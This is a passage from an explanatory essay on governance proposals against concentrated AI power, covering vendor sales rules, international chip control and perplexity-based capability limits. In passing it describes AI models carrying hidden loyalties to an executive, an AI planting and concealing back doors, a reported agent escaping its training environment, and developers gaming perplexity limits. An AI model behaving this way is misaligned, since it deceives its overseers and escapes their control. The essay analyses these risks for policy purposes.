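A penalty that looks large today, such as forfeiting $100 billion, might hardly matter if general AI makes the economy grow enormously. And the people who made the promise may no longer be in office. If each new administration has a one in five chance of wanting to break it, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the next three will. Power might also change the intentions of leaders who were sincere at the start.

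Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps after which trampling would be very difficult or impossible. More broadly, they sketch measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that shape AIs' behaviour, using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing how the government authorises the use of AIs. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

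Most of these measures would bind the government, but companies build the AI. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, since the government can buy a company's AI and foreign states may assume that the government controls the company. They cite research on Chinese military writers who saw DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

The leader in AI development could promise restraint before a general AI exists, and this would make everyone safer if others believed the promise. But the leader would be checking itself, and its promise would not help if its AI were misaligned, because the promise would not constrain the AI.

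### Selling the leader's AI and making it obey the law

Cotra worries more about the power of a company than that of a country. If the police and the army came to rely on an AI that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. Cotra proposes that a company should have to offer any model it uses internally for sale to everyone. It should also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently.

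The first rule could almost eliminate the lag, because everyone could buy the leading AI as soon as its owner began using it. With no lag, the first AI in the Lag-Attack-Defence model wins only if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence. Theft is the only other method of providing a second AI this quickly.

The customers would still be weaker than the company. If the company kept nine-tenths of its chips for its own use, it could run nine times as many copies of the AI as all its customers combined. The customers' copies would also have the same faults as the company's. A bank could use its copy to find a back door planted by a dishonest engineer, but the copy might well not report one that the AI itself had planted.

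Selling every model would sometimes be dangerous too. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic could have used Claude Mythos Preview internally only if it had also sold it to everyone else, including people who wanted to use it to hack into hospitals. A law could allow a delay for safety, but the company would have a lead again until the delay ended.

The second rule would help against a chief executive who gave an illegal order, but less against a government, which can change the law. A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully take over the AI companies, and that the president's officials would then control what the AIs were trained to value. A company also has many legal ways to gain power, such as buying its competitors' suppliers or doing most of a country's work more cheaply than anyone else.

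Cotra accepts that somebody outside the company would have to check compliance with both rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that would provide some of the necessary access. Evaluators from several independent organisations would work inside Anthropic and see about as much as its own risk teams do. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. They would also track how much AI research the AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power.

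Such evaluators would have a good chance of noticing a model that the company used but didn't sell. They would find it much harder to detect a hidden loyalty that appeared only when the chief executive gave a particular command. The plan is also voluntary, so the company could end the inspections when they became inconvenient, unless a law required them.

### Laboratories and chips under shared control

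Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, argued in 2023 for a network of publicly governed laboratories in several countries, which would develop safe AI and defences against dangerous AI. Their AI would serve as the counterweight. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or a government tried to use that AI to seize power, the others could resist. The laboratories could also share their safety research without worrying about profits, which might avoid much of the danger of a race.

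Lack of money could be the main thing that keeps them from arriving in time. A network whose funding depended on yearly votes in a dozen parliaments would struggle to keep up with companies that can spend billions of dollars on computing in a single quarter. Sharing methods also carries a risk. If all the laboratories used the best published method and it had a hidden flaw, all their AIs would have that flaw. The laboratories could deliberately try different methods, though some of those would presumably work less well.

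Countries could also share control of the chips. In a "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM, an international organisation would keep most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. The organisation could cut off a country that misused the AI. The member countries could watch the organisation and halt its work, first through shared off-switches and in extreme cases by acting alone. This would address the detection problem in ordinary MAIM, because spies wouldn't have to guess what was going on inside a rival's datacentre.

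If ten countries can each shut down the AI alone, and each independently has a 5% chance per year of doing so without good reason, there is about a 40% chance of at least one needless shutdown each year. If all ten must agree, one country that is secretly working with the organisation's managers can keep a dangerous AI running. Requiring three or four to agree would reduce both problems, but countries would then argue about which of them had a switch.

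The organisation would also have to find smaller and smaller secret projects. If better software cut the number of chips needed for a given AI by a factor of ten each year, inspectors who looked for projects with 100,000 chips today would have to find projects with 1,000 in two years. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. A secret AI project could need far fewer people, especially once AIs did most of the work.

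The first step may be the hardest, because the plan asks the leader to hand over its advantage before it can be sure that others aren't cheating, much as the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its atomic bombs before any inspections began. The United States has by far the most chips and would give up the most. It might agree while it still feared that someone else would win the race, but it would have much less reason to after winning.

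### Limits on how capable AI may become

Developers could instead agree to stop before any of them has an AI that could dominate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Their proposal would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

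Altman and Brockman say competition between developers helps to prevent a concentration of power. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that cautious laboratories will fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and testing of its strongest models because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause set the company back against its competitors.

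Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before it receives further training to be useful. If the model gives the correct next tokens in a text probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct token a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that developers promised not to go below. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests of AI have become obsolete.

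However, perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other rules would have to make up for. Lorica describes these drawbacks as the risk that developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

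Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, so it satisfies any limit. Inspectors would notice that, but a subtler trick could work nearly as well. If a model with a perplexity of 8 gave one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its measured perplexity would rise to 9. Inspectors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

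Larsen and colleagues think today's models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers with more reinforcement learning. These models could then probably build even more capable AIs without breaking the perplexity limit. The agreement might therefore slow everyone down for a while and then fail when a lead becomes most dangerous.

Unused discoveries would be another danger. Suppose developers keep improving their methods during the agreement, and the improvements would double a model's capability every six months. After two years, a company that broke the agreement could quickly build an AI 16 times as capable as the limit allowed. If it did so alone, it would gain the sudden lead that the limit was meant to prevent. Anyone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better training methods. They think even the simple version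 would do more good than harm, though, if a reasonable outsider judged compliance.

A lasting limit could also produce several equal AIs without a race, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while followers could keep working until they reached it. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Knowing this, the leader might accept a limit only if it expected to keep its advantage in some other way, such as having more chips.

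Constantin points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests penalties for states and companies that ignore agreed safety standards, from tariffs and financial restrictions to full trade embargoes. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten to use force. This looks like MAIM, but Brundage stresses that the threat would be based on a breach of a written standard. That would make the red line clearer, provided that inspectors could tell when somebody had crossed it.

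Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, doubt that inspectors could check AI itself without seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to recognise, for instance by giving it special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to rich markets. The cartel might reassure rival armies, but it would also give the most powerful developers a say in who could compete with them.

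### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control".

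The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Even if both countries keep such a promise, it doesn't limit how capable an AI either may build.

The incident channel could be useful sooner than any limit on capability. If a Chinese datacentre failed mysteriously during a crisis, the Chinese government might suspect American sabotage and prepare to retaliate. The Americans could use the channel to deny it, though the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe them.
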